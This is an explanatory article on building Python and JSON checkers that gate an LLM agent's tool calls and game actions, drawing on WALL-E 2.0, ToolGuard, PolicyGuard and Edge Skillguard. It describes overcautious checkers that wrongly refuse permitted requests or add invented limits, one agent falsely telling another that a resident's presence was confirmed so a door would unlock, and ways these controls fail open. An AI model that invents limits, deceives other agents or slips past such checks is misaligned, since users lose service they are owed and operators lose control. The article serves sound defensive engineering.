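# Turning constraints into Python checkers that accept or reject an LLM agent's actions

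## What an action checker is and what it can decide

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes. The model might choose moves in a game, steer a simulated robot around a kitchen, or answer an airline's customers and change their bookings. The agent's environment is the game, simulator or booking system in which its actions take effect. The agent reads a description of the current situation, proposes one action, receives the result, and then proposes another.

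An action checker is a small program that runs after an LLM agent proposes an action but before the action changes the environment. At that point, the action is only a short structured record, typically the name of a move or tool and its arguments. The checker reads this record along with a record of the environment's current state, then either allows the action or blocks it. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a short explanation instead of a result and can propose something else.

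Developers add checkers because language models often propose actions that cannot or should not be carried out. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, in a Kaggle chess competition between language models.

### The checker as a function

A checker is a function of two inputs:

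checker(state, action) → (accept or reject, feedback string)

The state is whatever structured record the developer makes available, such as a player's inventory or a row in a reservations table. The feedback string gives the agent the reason for the rejection and, ideally, what to do instead.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, had a language model write such functions for Mars, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. One of them covers crafting, which works only near a table. Reduced to three lines of logic, it looks like this:

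```python
def make_needs_table(state, action):
    if action["name"] == "make" and "table" not in state["near_objects"]:
        return "reject", "No table nearby. Walk to one before making a tool."
    return "accept", ""
```

Suppose the agent proposes to make a stone pickaxe. The state lists sand, a plant, grass and a table as nearby objects, and an inventory of two saplings, two wooden pickaxes and a wooden sword. Because "table" is in the list of nearby objects, the test on the second line is false and the function accepts the proposal. If the table were not in the list, the function would reject the same proposal and advise the agent to walk to a table.

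The accepted proposal would probably still fail, because the inventory contains no stone. Acceptance means only that the action satisfies the one constraint the function checks, so developers usually run several checkers on each action and allow it only if none rejects it.

Definitions of a checker differ in small ways. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call their checkers gates, and require that a gate always give the same answer for the same inputs, write nothing to the database and make no calls to a language model. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for embedding agents in other software, lets the system ask for confirmation as well as allow or deny an action. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives its guard the user's request, the policy, the proposed call and the visible state, but withholds anything that happens after execution. This restriction matters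 when developers test on old records, because a checker that reads a field the environment fills in only after execution could score perfectly on those records and be useless in live operation.

A checker also does less than a simulator, which has to predict what the environment will look like after an action. In a game like Mars, that depends partly on the weather and on wandering creatures, so Zhou and colleagues reduced the prediction to whether the action will succeed or fail.

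### Feasibility constraints and policy constraints

The table rule is a feasibility constraint, a condition that must hold for the environment to carry out the action. If the player is not near a table, crafting fails with or without a checker.

A policy constraint is a condition that the operator requires but the environment does not enforce. The standard example comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model acts as a customer-service agent under a written policy. In its airline domain, the policy makes cancellation depend on the fare class, the time since booking, insurance, and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. A cancellation tool of the kind Reddy and colleagues describe checks none of these conditions. It confirms that the reservation exists and sets its status to cancelled.

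Suppose a policy forbids changing basic economy tickets, and forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. A customer who booked such a ticket at 18:00 on 14 May writes at 15:00 on 15 May to ask for a different destination. The database would make the change even though the policy forbids it. The policy still allows the customer to cancel, since only 21 hours have passed. By 18:01 the policy forbids cancelling too, but the database would still cancel the ticket.

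The distinction matters mainly because it determines where a developer can learn whether an action satisfies the constraint. With a feasibility constraint, every attempted action either works or fails, so a developer can collect thousands of labelled examples without reading a rulebook. Both Zhou and colleagues and Lou and colleagues build on this. With a policy constraint, a forbidden cancellation returns the same success message as a permitted one. In the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues studied, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool error.

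The right answer for a policy constraint therefore has to come from outside the environment, such as from the policy document, a person reading transcripts or a benchmark's answer key. These sources are scarcer and, unlike a game's response to a move, open to interpretation. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that 66.3% of an unguarded agent's state-changing calls broke the airline policy under one reading of the clause on customer confirmation, and 36.8% under a more permissive reading.

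Whether a rule is a feasibility constraint or a policy constraint depends on the tool, not on the rule's wording. Reddy and colleagues distinguish policy-permissive tools, which execute any well-formed call, from self-enforcing tools, which check the relevant conditions themselves. The retail domain of τ²-bench has self-enforcing tools. Its cancellation tool checks that the order is pending and that the stated reason is valid. If either check fails, the tool raises an error and changes nothing. "Only pending orders can be cancelled" is therefore a feasibility constraint in this domain, but it would be a policy constraint if the tool didn't check the order's status.

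A checker on a self-enforcing tool only repeats the tool's own test, and it does harm if it is wrong. Reddy and colleagues tried gates in the retail domain and saw no improvement. One gate had a coding mistake that made it block corrected retries the tool would have accepted. They advise skipping redundant gates or putting the policy inside the tool, which seems right for any operator who can edit the tool. Games are a partial exception. An illegal chess move can lose the game, so it is worth catching before the environment does.

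Generated rules do not always distinguish actions that the game would block from actions that are merely inadvisable. Most of the rules that Zhou and colleagues publish for Mars state conditions under which an action "will fail". One instead states that the action of placing a table "should not be executed" when another is already in view. This is advice about saving wood, and nothing in the rule suggests that the game would block the second table. But the Python version returns a message beginning "Action failed", so an agent reading it would treat the advice as a limit imposed by the game.

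### Missed violations and wrong refusals

A checker can be wrong in two directions. A missed violation is an action that breaks the constraint but gets past the checker. A wrong refusal is an action that satisfies the constraint but that the checker rejects. How easily a developer will notice either error depends on the type of constraint:

| | Missed violation | Wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility constraint | The action reaches the environment and fails there, usually with an error | The environment never receives the action, so nothing shows that it would have worked |
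| Policy constraint on a permissive tool | The action succeeds and looks like any other success | A customer fails to get something the policy allows, and may or may not complain |

Wrong refusals can stop an agent from using any of its tools. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from a policy that required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that step.

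*AgentPolicyForge* measures a checker's errors using recall, the share of violating calls that the checker flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of compliant calls that it flags. The rate of missed violations is one minus recall. Both measures are needed because a checker that rejects everything has perfect recall, and one that accepts everything has no false positives. In *AgentPolicyForge*, several levels of intervention count as flags in both measures, but only the highest level prevents the call.

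Some errors are unrelated to the constraint. The three-line function above looks up `state["near_objects"]`. If the state lacks that entry, Python raises an exception and the function returns no verdict, so the surrounding program needs a default. A fail-open system accepts the action when the checker crashes or lacks a fact it needs, and a fail-closed system rejects it. Reddy and colleagues' program fails open on crashes. It records the error and lets the call proceed, so that bugs in the gates do not create new wrong refusals. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against policies written in the formal language Lean 4, is fail-closed.

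The better default depends on whether anything else would stop a bad action. If a feasibility checker fails open, the environment still rejects an impossible action, and the agent loses a step. If a policy checker fails open in front of a permissive tool, nothing else stops the action, and a crash can let a violation through unnoticed. Reddy and colleagues' choice to fail open is reasonable in a benchmark that measures completed tasks, but it would be harder to defend for a tool that sends money. The drawback of failing closed is that every gap in the data blocks legitimate work.

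The default when information is missing may be an accident of coding style. Another of Zhou and colleagues' crafting rules, a single function, rejects when one kind of information is missing and accepts when another is. It looks up the materials a tool requires in a knowledge graph, a stored set of links such as "table consumes 2 wood". If the state has no list of nearby objects, the code substitutes an empty list, finds no table in it, and rejects the action. If the knowledge graph has no entry for the tool, the code substitutes an empty set of materials, finds nothing missing, and accepts the action.

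### What a checker can and cannot decide

A checker can decide a constraint only if the state and arguments it receives contain enough information. Reddy and colleagues call such rules state-decidable. For example, a checker can decide whether a cabin is basic economy by comparing the reservation's cabin field with a fixed value. It cannot decide whether the customer sounded sure, because no field records this and two people reading the same conversation could disagree. To record it, someone would first have to make the judgement the checker was supposed to make. Reddy and colleagues therefore exclude policies that call for legal interpretation, human judgement or the resolution of ambiguity.

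Many useful rules lie between these two examples, and developers can often make them checkable by adding information to the state. For example, a rule may require an agent to read a record before changing it. The booking database doesn't record what the agent has read, but a session log does, and one of Reddy and colleagues' gates enforces this rule. Policies in *LEANGUARD* can also refer to earlier steps in the execution history. An operator can also replace a vague condition with a decidable one, such as requiring an explicit "yes" to a message that lists the proposed changes. The checker then enforces the new condition, which a customer can satisfy by typing "yes" without reading the list.

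Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims. The checker would add nothing if an agent could establish that the customer had confirmed simply by saying so. Even the user's messages are good evidence for only some facts. They can establish whom the user asked to pay, but not when a booking took place. In one of the airline tasks, the customer gives a false account to get a cancellation that the policy forbids, but this does not affect a checker that reads the booking time from the database.

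Some policies don't involve an action that a checker can inspect. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say, because their checkers examine tool calls, not messages to customers. A checker also has nothing to inspect when an agent fails to act. It can block a refund that lacks a required approval, but it cannot make an agent propose a refund that the customer is owed.

### Origins in AI planning

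The idea of attaching a test to each action comes from AI planning, the field concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Each operator had a name with parameters, a set of preconditions and a set of effects. For example, pushing an object from one place to another required both the object and the robot to be at the starting place. An operator was applicable if the program could prove its preconditions from its current description of the world. Later work often treats a state as a set of facts, which makes the test simpler. In *ACPBench* (2024), a collection of test questions about planning, an action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that every precondition is among the facts that hold. The table rule in Mars is a precondition in this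 sense. A checker keeps an operator's preconditions and drops its effects.

For decades people wrote the preconditions by hand, and from 1998 they often used a shared notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language. In 2024 several groups began using language models to write such conditions as code. WorldCoder wrote and ran programs that simulated its environment, and the first version of WALL-E learned rules about which actions would fail. GuardAgent applied the approach to policy by having a language model generate and run guardrail code for each request. A classical planner takes its preconditions as given, but a condition written by a language model may be wrong, so the developer has to check it.

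## Collecting constraints from experience, documents and knowledge graphs

A language model can turn a constraint into code only after a person or program has stated it. In a game, the rules may be unwritten, so the agent has to discover them by breaking them. A company usually has a policy document, but it rarely specifies which sentences apply to which tool.

### Learning rules from failed actions

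WALL-E 2.0, the system that Zhou and colleagues built for Mars, uses a language model both as the agent that proposes actions and as a "world model" that predicts whether each action will succeed. Zhou and colleagues compare each prediction with what happened in the game. A mismatch means that the model's general knowledge is wrong about this game. Mars produces many mismatches by design, because its worlds alter terrain, creatures and recipes. For example, a table may require diamonds, and cows may shoot arrows.

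The rules come from the record of real transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken in it and the result. In the prompt, the language model receives a recent batch of transitions and the rules it has already found, and it must propose as many new rules as possible that agree with the whole batch. Each rule must describe a condition under which an action fails and include a "checking method" that specifies which fields of the state to inspect. For the table rule, the method was to look for "table" in the list of nearby objects.

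Asking only for rules that predict failure makes the rules easier to combine. Such a rule needs to identify only one missing precondition, whereas a rule that predicts success has to list every precondition of the action, such as a table, enough wood and enough stone. The system can therefore add rules one at a time, and an incomplete set will accept some actions that fail instead of blocking actions that would have worked.

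The Mars state lists visible and nearby objects separately, and a table can be visible but too far away to use, so "no table around" could refer to either list. The checking method removes this ambiguity, which would otherwise appear in the code.

The prompt also tells the model not to mention specific items or tools, but the model often does so anyway. The published rules for Mars include one about mining iron, one about plants, and one about placing a sapling in front of a table. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent finds, cleans and heats objects, one rule requires the agent to be at the fridge before opening it, and another requires the same for drawers. Neither applies to cabinets or the microwave, although the state describes them in the same way. WALL-E 2.0 discards rules that correct none of the world model's mistakes, so it may not have needed a rule for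 cabinets. But a developer who reused the published rules as standalone checkers would not catch an agent trying to open a cabinet without being at it.

Rules learned from a few transitions can also be wrong. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the system, included a step in which the language model revised or dropped old rules in light of new transitions. The 2025 version omits this step and instead adds new rules to the old ones, relying on tests of the generated code to remove the bad ones.

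### What a success-or-failure label leaves out

A world model that predicts only whether an action succeeds or fails doesn't need to forecast weather or creatures. Zhou and colleagues argue that this loses little, because the next state follows from the result. For example, if the agent crafts a table, the number of tables goes up and the amount of materials goes down.

This argument depends on already knowing the effects of a successful action, which are often unknown in Mars. In some worlds, mining stone yields wood, trees drop iron, or eating a cow reduces the player's health. An agent that eats a cow and loses health has still performed a successful action, so a rule about when actions fail won't stop it from eating another.

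A learned rule can also be too strict when an action's outcome depends on chance. Gathering resources at night in Mars often fails because hostile creatures interfere, but it sometimes works. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method typically treats such cases as failures. The resulting checker would reject some attempts that would have succeeded. It might also prevent the agent from collecting evidence that the rule is too strict, since a blocked action produces no new transition. A developer could reduce this risk by counting outcomes and keeping a rule only if the action has failed every time the rule's condition held, over a reasonable number of attempts.

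Experience also covers only what the agent has tried. An agent that has never reached a diamond has no failed attempts from which to learn the constraints on mining one. This kind of experience also won't reveal a policy constraint if the tool carries out actions that the policy forbids.

### Storing recipes in a knowledge graph

A checker can't apply some general rules without further data. For example, under one of the Mars rules, making a tool fails if the player lacks the required materials. This rule holds in every world, but the checker also needs data on what each tool requires, which the knowledge graph supplies.

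To build the graph, a language model reads a history of transitions and writes links between entities. Each link has a starting entity *u*, an ending entity *v*, and a label with a relation and a quantity. The prompt gives two example links, for "a wooden sword requires a table" and "a table consumes 2 wood".

Suppose an agent fails to place a table with one piece of wood, then succeeds with five. From these results alone, the requirement could be two, three, four or five pieces. If the next state shows three pieces left, the model can infer that the table consumed two. The prompt makes this inference somewhat harder than necessary because it presents each transition as an initial state, an action and a true-or-false result, so the model has to compare one transition with the next to find the drop. The amount consumed may also differ from the amount required, since a game could require five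 pieces and consume only two.

The published crafting checker does not search the graph link by link. It looks up the name of a tool and expects to get back a set of materials with amounts. A program therefore has to convert the list of links into a lookup table, which could be done like this:

```python
edges = [
    {"u": "table", "v": "wood",
     "label": {"relation": "consumes", "quantity": "2"}},
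    {"u": "wooden_sword", "v": "table",
     "label": {"relation": "requires", "quantity": None}},
]

materials = {}
for edge in edges:
    label = edge["label"]
    if label["relation"] == "consumes":
        item = materials.setdefault(edge["u"], {})
        item[edge["v"]] = int(label["quantity"])

# materials is now {"table": {"wood": 2}}
```

The conversion is short, but one easy mistake is to get the direction of the links wrong. The formal definition in Zhou and colleagues' paper links each material to its product, so wood points to table, while the examples in their prompt link the product to the material. If the links followed the formal definition, the code above would produce `{"wood": {"table": 2}}`. A checker that looked up "table" would find no entry and accept the action without crashing, so the developer might not notice the error.

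The quantity is also easy to mishandle because the prompt's example stores it as the text `'2'`, not the number 2. Python raises an error when code checks whether a number is smaller than a piece of text. Without the call to `int`, the checker would crash on every table, and the outcome would depend on whether the system accepts or rejects actions when a checker crashes.

The code also has to distinguish between types of link. Making a wooden sword requires a table nearby, not in the player's inventory. If the code stored this requirement with the "consumes" links and treated its missing quantity as one, the checker would search the inventory for a table. Players in Mars place tables directly in the world and never carry them, so the checker would reject every attempt to make a sword. The code above avoids this by keeping only the "consumes" links and leaving the nearby table to a separate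 rule.

### Tracking locations in a scene graph

Recipes stay fixed within a world, but objects move. An agent in ALFWorld also sees only part of the house at a time, and it learns what is in the fridge by opening it. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a scene graph, a running record of which objects the agent has seen and where. They update it at each step *t* as follows:

G(t) = f(o(t)) ∪ G(t−1)

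Here o(t) is what the agent observes at that step, and f extracts object locations from it. The union adds the new links to the old ones.

For example, a checker for the "go to" action rejects a move if the agent's hands are empty and it has already searched the destination without finding the target object. The feedback then gives a location where the agent has seen the object, or lists places it has not yet explored. The agent could physically make the rejected move, but the checker rejects it to save steps.

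Taken literally, the formula only adds links. If the agent sees a lettuce in the fridge and then moves it to the countertop, the graph will place the lettuce in both locations, and the checker might later send the agent back to the fridge for it. The "go to" checker also treats a place as unexplored if its list of contents includes the label "Unexplored". If that label remained after the first visit, the checker would never reject a return trip. Replacing a location's whole list each time the agent looks inside would fix both problems.

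### How much the graphs help

Zhou and colleagues tested rules and graphs separately and together. Reward in Mars is mostly the number of achievements the agent unlocks, with small adjustments for health lost and regained. The ALFWorld figures are the percentage of the 134 test tasks the agent completed.

| Knowledge available | Mars reward | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.1 | 95% |
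| Graphs only | 4.4 | 88% |
| Rules and graphs | 6.7 | 98% |

Combining rules with graphs worked best in both environments, but the experiment can't show how much each kind of knowledge contributes. The system ran rules as code whenever it had them, but when it had only graphs, it put them in the model's prompt, where the model could ignore them. The low scores for graphs alone may therefore reflect weaker enforcement. The experiment also never tests the knowledge graph and the scene graph separately.

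Adding graphs to rules gains about four tasks out of 134 in ALFWorld. The gain in Mars is larger but uneven. The "rules only" figures match those reported for the 2024 system, so the results for individual worlds can be roughly compared. Average reward rose from 3.9 to 6.4 where only the recipes and other task dependencies had changed, as one would expect if a stored recipe helps. But it also rose from 10.5 to 13.8 where only the survival settings had changed, and it fell slightly, from 3.6 to 3.2, where both had changed. Each figure is an average of nine trials, and the variation between trials was often larger than these differences. The graphs probably help overall, but the results give little evidence of why.

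### Mapping policy sentences to tools

When constraints come from a written policy, the developer has to find every sentence that limits a given tool. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, a system from IBM Research that automates this step and turns policy documents into Python checkers. Its mapper takes a policy document and descriptions of the agent's tools, and produces a list of policy items for each tool. Each item has a name, a description, the sentences in the document that support it, and examples of requests that comply with or violate it.

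For example, one passage in an airline's policy lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers with economy or basic economy tickets need travel insurance to cancel. The agent must also get explicit confirmation from the customer before cancelling. The mapper should attach all these conditions to the cancellation tool.

The language model builds the mapping in several passes:

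1. It lists the policies that apply to each tool and cites the supporting sentences.
2. It rereads the document for policies that it missed.
3. It splits compound policies into smaller ones and merges duplicates.
4. It asks whether a checker could decide each policy from the tool's arguments, the conversation or earlier tool calls. It archives the policies that fail this test, with an explanation for a human reviewer.
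5. It corrects the citations and writes the examples.

A domain expert can then edit the result in an interface that shows which parts of the document the mapping has not used.

The splitting step needs care when a policy contains the word "or". ToolGuard writes a separate function for each policy item and allows a call only if every function accepts it. Suppose the mapper turned "within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight" into two independent items. The checker would require both conditions, so it would refuse a customer whose flight the airline had cancelled once 24 hours had passed since booking. Alternatives have to stay together in one item, or each has to mention the other as an exception.

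Zwerdling and colleagues measured the mapper's accuracy against a correct mapping they wrote by hand for the 14 tools in the airline domain of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Precision is the share of the mapper's sentence-to-tool assignments that are correct, recall is the share of the correct assignments that the mapper found, and F1 combines the two into one score.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
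|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The models rarely attached a sentence to the wrong tool, but most missed a substantial share of the sentences they should have found. They did worse on longer documents. Adding retail policies from an unrelated company after the airline policy lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.80 to 0.65, and adding irrelevant airline policies lowered it to 0.67. When the relevant text came last, F1 fell less, to 0.71 and 0.73. Real company manuals are usually longer than a benchmark's policy, so these lower scores are probably closer to practice than the original 0.80.

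Zwerdling and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, because an expert can delete a wrong sentence more easily than notice a missing one. Recall also matters because the models that write the checker and its tests both work from the mapping. If the mapper drops the sentence about insurance, neither the checker nor its tests will cover insurance. The checker can then pass every test and still allow forbidden cancellations, which a permissive tool will carry out.

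The loss is visible only when measured against an independent standard. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand for the finished checkers. Checkers built from the human-made mapping passed 82% of these tests on average, compared with 75% for checkers built from GPT-4o's mapping.

### Mapping with newer models

More recent evidence suggests that models now miss fewer sentences but still distort some of them. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, had GPT 5.4 write a checklist for each tool that can change something in the τ²-bench airline domain, then compared the checklists with the policy by hand. Of 43 separate requirements in the policy, the checklists stated 34 exactly and 8 partially. They missed one, which forbids changing the cabin class after the passenger has flown part of the trip.

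These figures are not directly comparable with ToolGuard's recall, because Kang and colleagues counted requirements across the whole policy, while ToolGuard counted sentences for each tool. But requirements now seem to be left out completely much less often, at least for a policy of 167 lines.

The distortions would matter more in Python than they did in PolicyGuard, because a checker compiled from distorted checklist items would refuse legitimate requests every time. The checklists repeatedly gave a free baggage allowance of three bags instead of the policy's four. They also required customers to supply their own reservation number, although the policy lets the agent look it up. Of the 48 checklist items, 5 included a requirement that the policy does not contain.

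PolicyGuard has some protection against this, because a language model reads the checklist alongside the original policy before each decision. When Kang and colleagues removed the policy text and blocked a call whenever any checklist item was unmet, success on tasks that required changing a booking fell from 44% to 29%. The stricter blocking rule may explain part of that drop, but a compiled checker is strict in the same way and has no policy text to consult.

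The wording of the extraction prompt can introduce errors. *EDGEGEN* (2026), a system that generates test tasks for agents, prompts a model to extract an exact number of rules from an agent's specification. A fixed number is reasonable for producing varied tests, but for a checker it could make the model leave out real constraints or pad the list with weak ones. If the prompt asks for every candidate instead, most may be unusable. In Yu and colleagues' system, only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline domain passed the later checks.

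Developers of these systems still rely on people to catch such errors. According to *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the PyPI page for the released version of ToolGuard, a human needs to review the mapping before the code generation step, which is why the two steps are separate. In the original paper, human review was optional. For *LEANGUARD*, a model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, producing 45 rules for 43 tools in the retail, airline and telecom domains. Two of the final rules were still stricter than the benchmark's policy.

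A reviewer should also note which facts each constraint depends on. Kang and colleagues sorted the airline policy's 43 requirements this way. Only 14, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, could be decided from the arguments of the tool call alone. Another 10 needed information from an earlier lookup, such as the customer's membership level. The remaining 19 depended at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the agent had offered insurance.

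## Turning a constraint into a Python function

Once a constraint names the fields to inspect, a language model can usually turn it into Python with a single prompt. Handling cases that the constraint doesn't cover is harder. A rule about crafting doesn't apply to sleeping and may not cover a tool with no known recipe, but the function still has to return a verdict in both cases.

### The translation prompt

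Zhou and colleagues publish the prompt that WALL-E 2.0 uses for this step. It asks the model for a function that mirrors the logic of a learned rule, and it supplies sample states and actions along with the contents of the graphs. Slightly simplified, the function has to follow this template:

```python
def expected_rule_code(state, action, knowledge_graph):
    # Your code here
    return feedback, success, suggestion
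```

The third argument is whichever graph the rule might need. The published functions for Mars take the knowledge graph, and those for ALFWorld take the scene graph. Because the function receives the graph each time it runs, it can use a recipe that the agent learned after the model wrote the code.

The function returns three values:

- `success` is true if the function accepts the action and false if it rejects it.
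- `feedback` describes the result, for example that no table is nearby.
- `suggestion` tells the agent what to do instead if the action fails. The prompt provides sentence patterns for this, including one that names the material and the crafting platform an item needs.

In some systems the function does less. In the games that Lou and colleagues studied, the generated function only decides whether a move is legal, and the agent gets the same "illegal action" warning whatever was wrong with the move. A specific message is easy to produce, since each rejection comes from a particular test in the code.

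The prompt also specifies that an action counts as a success if the rule doesn't concern it. Without this instruction, a function for the table rule might return false for every action other than "make", and an agent running several such functions together could have every action rejected.

As a result, a `success` value of true can mean either that the action passed the test or that the test didn't apply. Zhou and colleagues' formal description has a separate "null" output for rules that don't apply, but their published functions return true in both cases. In WALL-E 2.0, code rules override the world model's predictions, so if every "true" counted as a prediction of success, the table rule could override a correct prediction that mining would fail. The surrounding program therefore has to act only on "false", and it should ignore the text returned with an acceptance, which is often "Action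 executed successfully" even though the action hasn't run yet.

### Running one rule by hand

One of the published rules for Mars, Rule 8, covers both requirements for crafting. Making a tool fails if there is no table nearby or if the player lacks the materials. This is a shortened version of its code:

```python
def can_make(state, action, graph):
    if action["action_name"] != "make":
        return "", True, ""
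    if "table" not in state["near_objects"]:
        return "No table nearby.", False, "Move closer to a table."
    tool = action["args"]["tool_name"]
    needs = graph.get(tool, {})
    for item, amount in needs.items():
        if state["inventory"].get(item, 0) < amount:
            return f"Not enough {item}.", False, f"Collect more {item}."
    return "", True, ""
```

Suppose the agent has learned only one recipe, so the graph is `{"wood_pickaxe": {"wood": 2}}`. The function gives these verdicts in three different states:

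| Nearby objects | Inventory | Tool to make | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass, tree | 3 wood | wood pickaxe | Reject: "No table nearby." |
| grass, table | 1 wood | wood pickaxe | Reject: "Not enough wood." |
| grass, table | empty | wood sword | Accept |

Without a table, the function stops at its second test, before checking the wood. With a table but only one piece of wood, it finds that the pickaxe needs two and rejects the action.

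The wood sword has no entry in the graph, so `graph.get(tool, {})` returns an empty set of materials and the function accepts, as if the sword needed no materials. But a missing entry only means that the recipe is unknown. The code uses the same shortcut for the inventory, where it is correct because the player doesn't have any item that isn't listed.

An entry can be missing even after the agent has learned the recipe. The prompt that builds the graph gives "wooden_sword" as an example, while the sample state lists "wood_sword". If the graph kept the first spelling and the agent proposed the second, the lookup would fail every time.

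One extra line before the lookup fixes the problem:

```python
    if tool not in graph: return f"No recipe for {tool}.", False, "Make another tool."
```

The new line prevents the agent from learning a new recipe by trying to make the tool. It would also block a tool that needs no materials, unless the graph has an explicit empty entry for it. As with crashes, accepting is probably the better default in a game, and rejecting is safer where money is at stake. A developer can also accept the action and report in the feedback that the recipe is unknown.

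If the graph still stores the quantity as the text `"2"`, the second state in the table makes the function crash:

```
TypeError: '<' not supported between instances of 'int' and 'str'
```

The other two states would still produce the same verdicts, because the function either returns before the comparison or has nothing to compare. A developer who tested only those states would miss the bug.

### When the code enforces a different rule

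A generated function can run without errors and still enforce something other than the rule. Under another Mars rule, placing an object fails if the player lacks the required materials. The function as published instead checks whether the player is carrying the object itself. This works for stone and saplings, which players carry. But players never carry tables, so the function rejects every attempt to place one and returns a message to collect or craft one first. The function receives the knowledge graph, which could hold the real recipe, but doesn't use it.

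A function can also reject an action correctly but give the wrong advice. Under one rule for ALFWorld, heating an object fails unless the object is in the microwave. Zhou and colleagues reported the opposite in 2024, that the agent has to be at the microwave with the object in its hand. The newer function rejects heating when the agent is holding the object somewhere else, which is correct under the 2024 rule, but it then suggests placing the object in the microwave. An agent that followed this advice would no longer be holding the object, so the heating would fail.

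Sometimes the translation improves on the rule. The rule for opening a fridge tests whether the target is "fridge", but ALFWorld gives its objects names like "fridge 1", so an exact comparison would never match. The model's code instead tests whether the name contains "fridge".

These examples suggest that a developer should compare each function with its rule and test it on at least one action that should pass. Testing one legal table placement would have exposed the first error.

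### Checkers that call a language model

Some rules depend on facts that are in neither the state nor the graph. For example, mining stone in Mars requires "a wood pickaxe or better", but nothing in the state ranks the tools. For rules that require general knowledge, the 2024 version of the prompt lets the generated code call a ready-made function, `LLM_request`, which sends a question to GPT-4 and returns the answer. The 2025 prompt, as printed, no longer mentions this function, but two of the published Mars rules still use it.

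To check rule 4 for mining, the code asks a model whether each inventory item other than a wood pickaxe is better than a wood pickaxe. With the sample inventory of saplings, wood pickaxes and a wood sword, it asks about the saplings and the sword, even though the player already has the required pickaxe. The question also doesn't mention mining, so a model might reasonably answer that an iron sword is better than a wood pickaxe. The checker would then let a player with only an iron sword try to mine stone. And because the code accepts only the exact text "True", it would treat "True." as a no.

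Rule 7 for crafting queries the model for the materials a tool requires. The code then treats the answer as a lookup table of materials and quantities, so it would crash if the model returned ordinary text. A well-formed answer could be worse, because it would come from the model's general knowledge of games like Minecraft, and Mars deliberately changes the recipes to make that knowledge wrong. The 2024 system had no knowledge graph and ran in ordinary Minecraft, where querying GPT-4 made more sense. Rule 8 gets the same information from the graph.

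A checker that calls a model is also no longer deterministic, so the same state and action can produce different verdicts. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with language models that decided whether a smart lock should open. Each model read a written policy, the state of the home and a request, and answered "allow" or "deny". The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the output, and received 60 requests that the policy forbids, each more than once. One model gave the same verdict every time for all 60 requests, while three others changed their verdicts on one, eight and nine of them. These were fairly small models that ran on a single graphics card, so larger ones may be more consistent. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but a provider can still change the model behind the call.

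Because of this instability, a checker can pass a test one day and fail it the next, and a developer investigating a wrong refusal may not be able to reproduce it. Reddy and colleagues' definition of a gate rules out model calls.

The developer can often ask the model once, while writing the checker, and store the answer. The published rule for mining iron works this way. Its code lists the acceptable pickaxes (stone, iron and diamond) and checks whether the player has one of them. If the list is wrong, a person can see the mistake and correct it.

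### Free Python or rules stored as data

Python lets the model write any test it can describe, but the model can also write functions that crash, call other models or accept missing data without warning. Alternatively, the developer can write one small program that supports a fixed list of conditions, and the model can write each rule as structured data for that program to read. Yu and colleagues' NOMOS also limits its rules to a fixed vocabulary.

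Zhan and colleagues take this approach in Edge Skillguard, a system for agents that control physical devices. They were concerned about one agent sending another a message such as "unlock the front door; resident presence has been confirmed" when nobody has confirmed anything. A simplified part of their policy for the front door could look like this:

```json
{
  "guards": [
    {"path": "state.presence_source", "op": "in",
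     "values": ["phone", "cam", "button"]},
    {"path": "state.presence_observed_at", "op": "fresher_than",
     "duration_sec": 30}
  ],
  "deny": [
    {"path": "state.deny_mode", "op": "in",
     "values": ["vacation", "lockdown"]}
  ]
}
```

The door opens only if every guard holds and no deny condition matches. In this case, a phone, camera or button must have detected the resident within the last 30 seconds, and the home must not be in vacation or lockdown mode. If the last reading is 187 seconds old, the program rejects the request and reports the reading's age and the limit. The program never reads the text of the message, so a false claim there about the resident has no effect. The full policy also requires a lease, a permission that the home's main agent issues to a particular agent for a particular action.

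The seven operators test whether a value equals or differs from a constant, whether it is in or outside a list, whether a list includes a value, whether a timestamp is recent, and whether two fields match.

#### What the fixed format makes easier

The developer has to decide only once how to treat missing data. In Edge Skillguard, a guard fails if its field is missing or has the wrong type, whichever operator it uses. So a rule that depended on an unknown recipe would reject the action by default, without an extra line in each function. The program also does not load a policy that has no guards or uses an unknown operator, which catches some mistakes before any request arrives.

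A deny condition doesn't match when its field is missing. If the home's mode disappeared from the state while the residents were on vacation, the vacation rule would no longer keep the door locked. This conflicts with Zhan and colleagues' stated requirement that the system deny a request when any field it refers to is absent. A policy author can avoid the problem by writing the rule as a guard that requires the mode not to be in the list, because guards fail when their field is missing.

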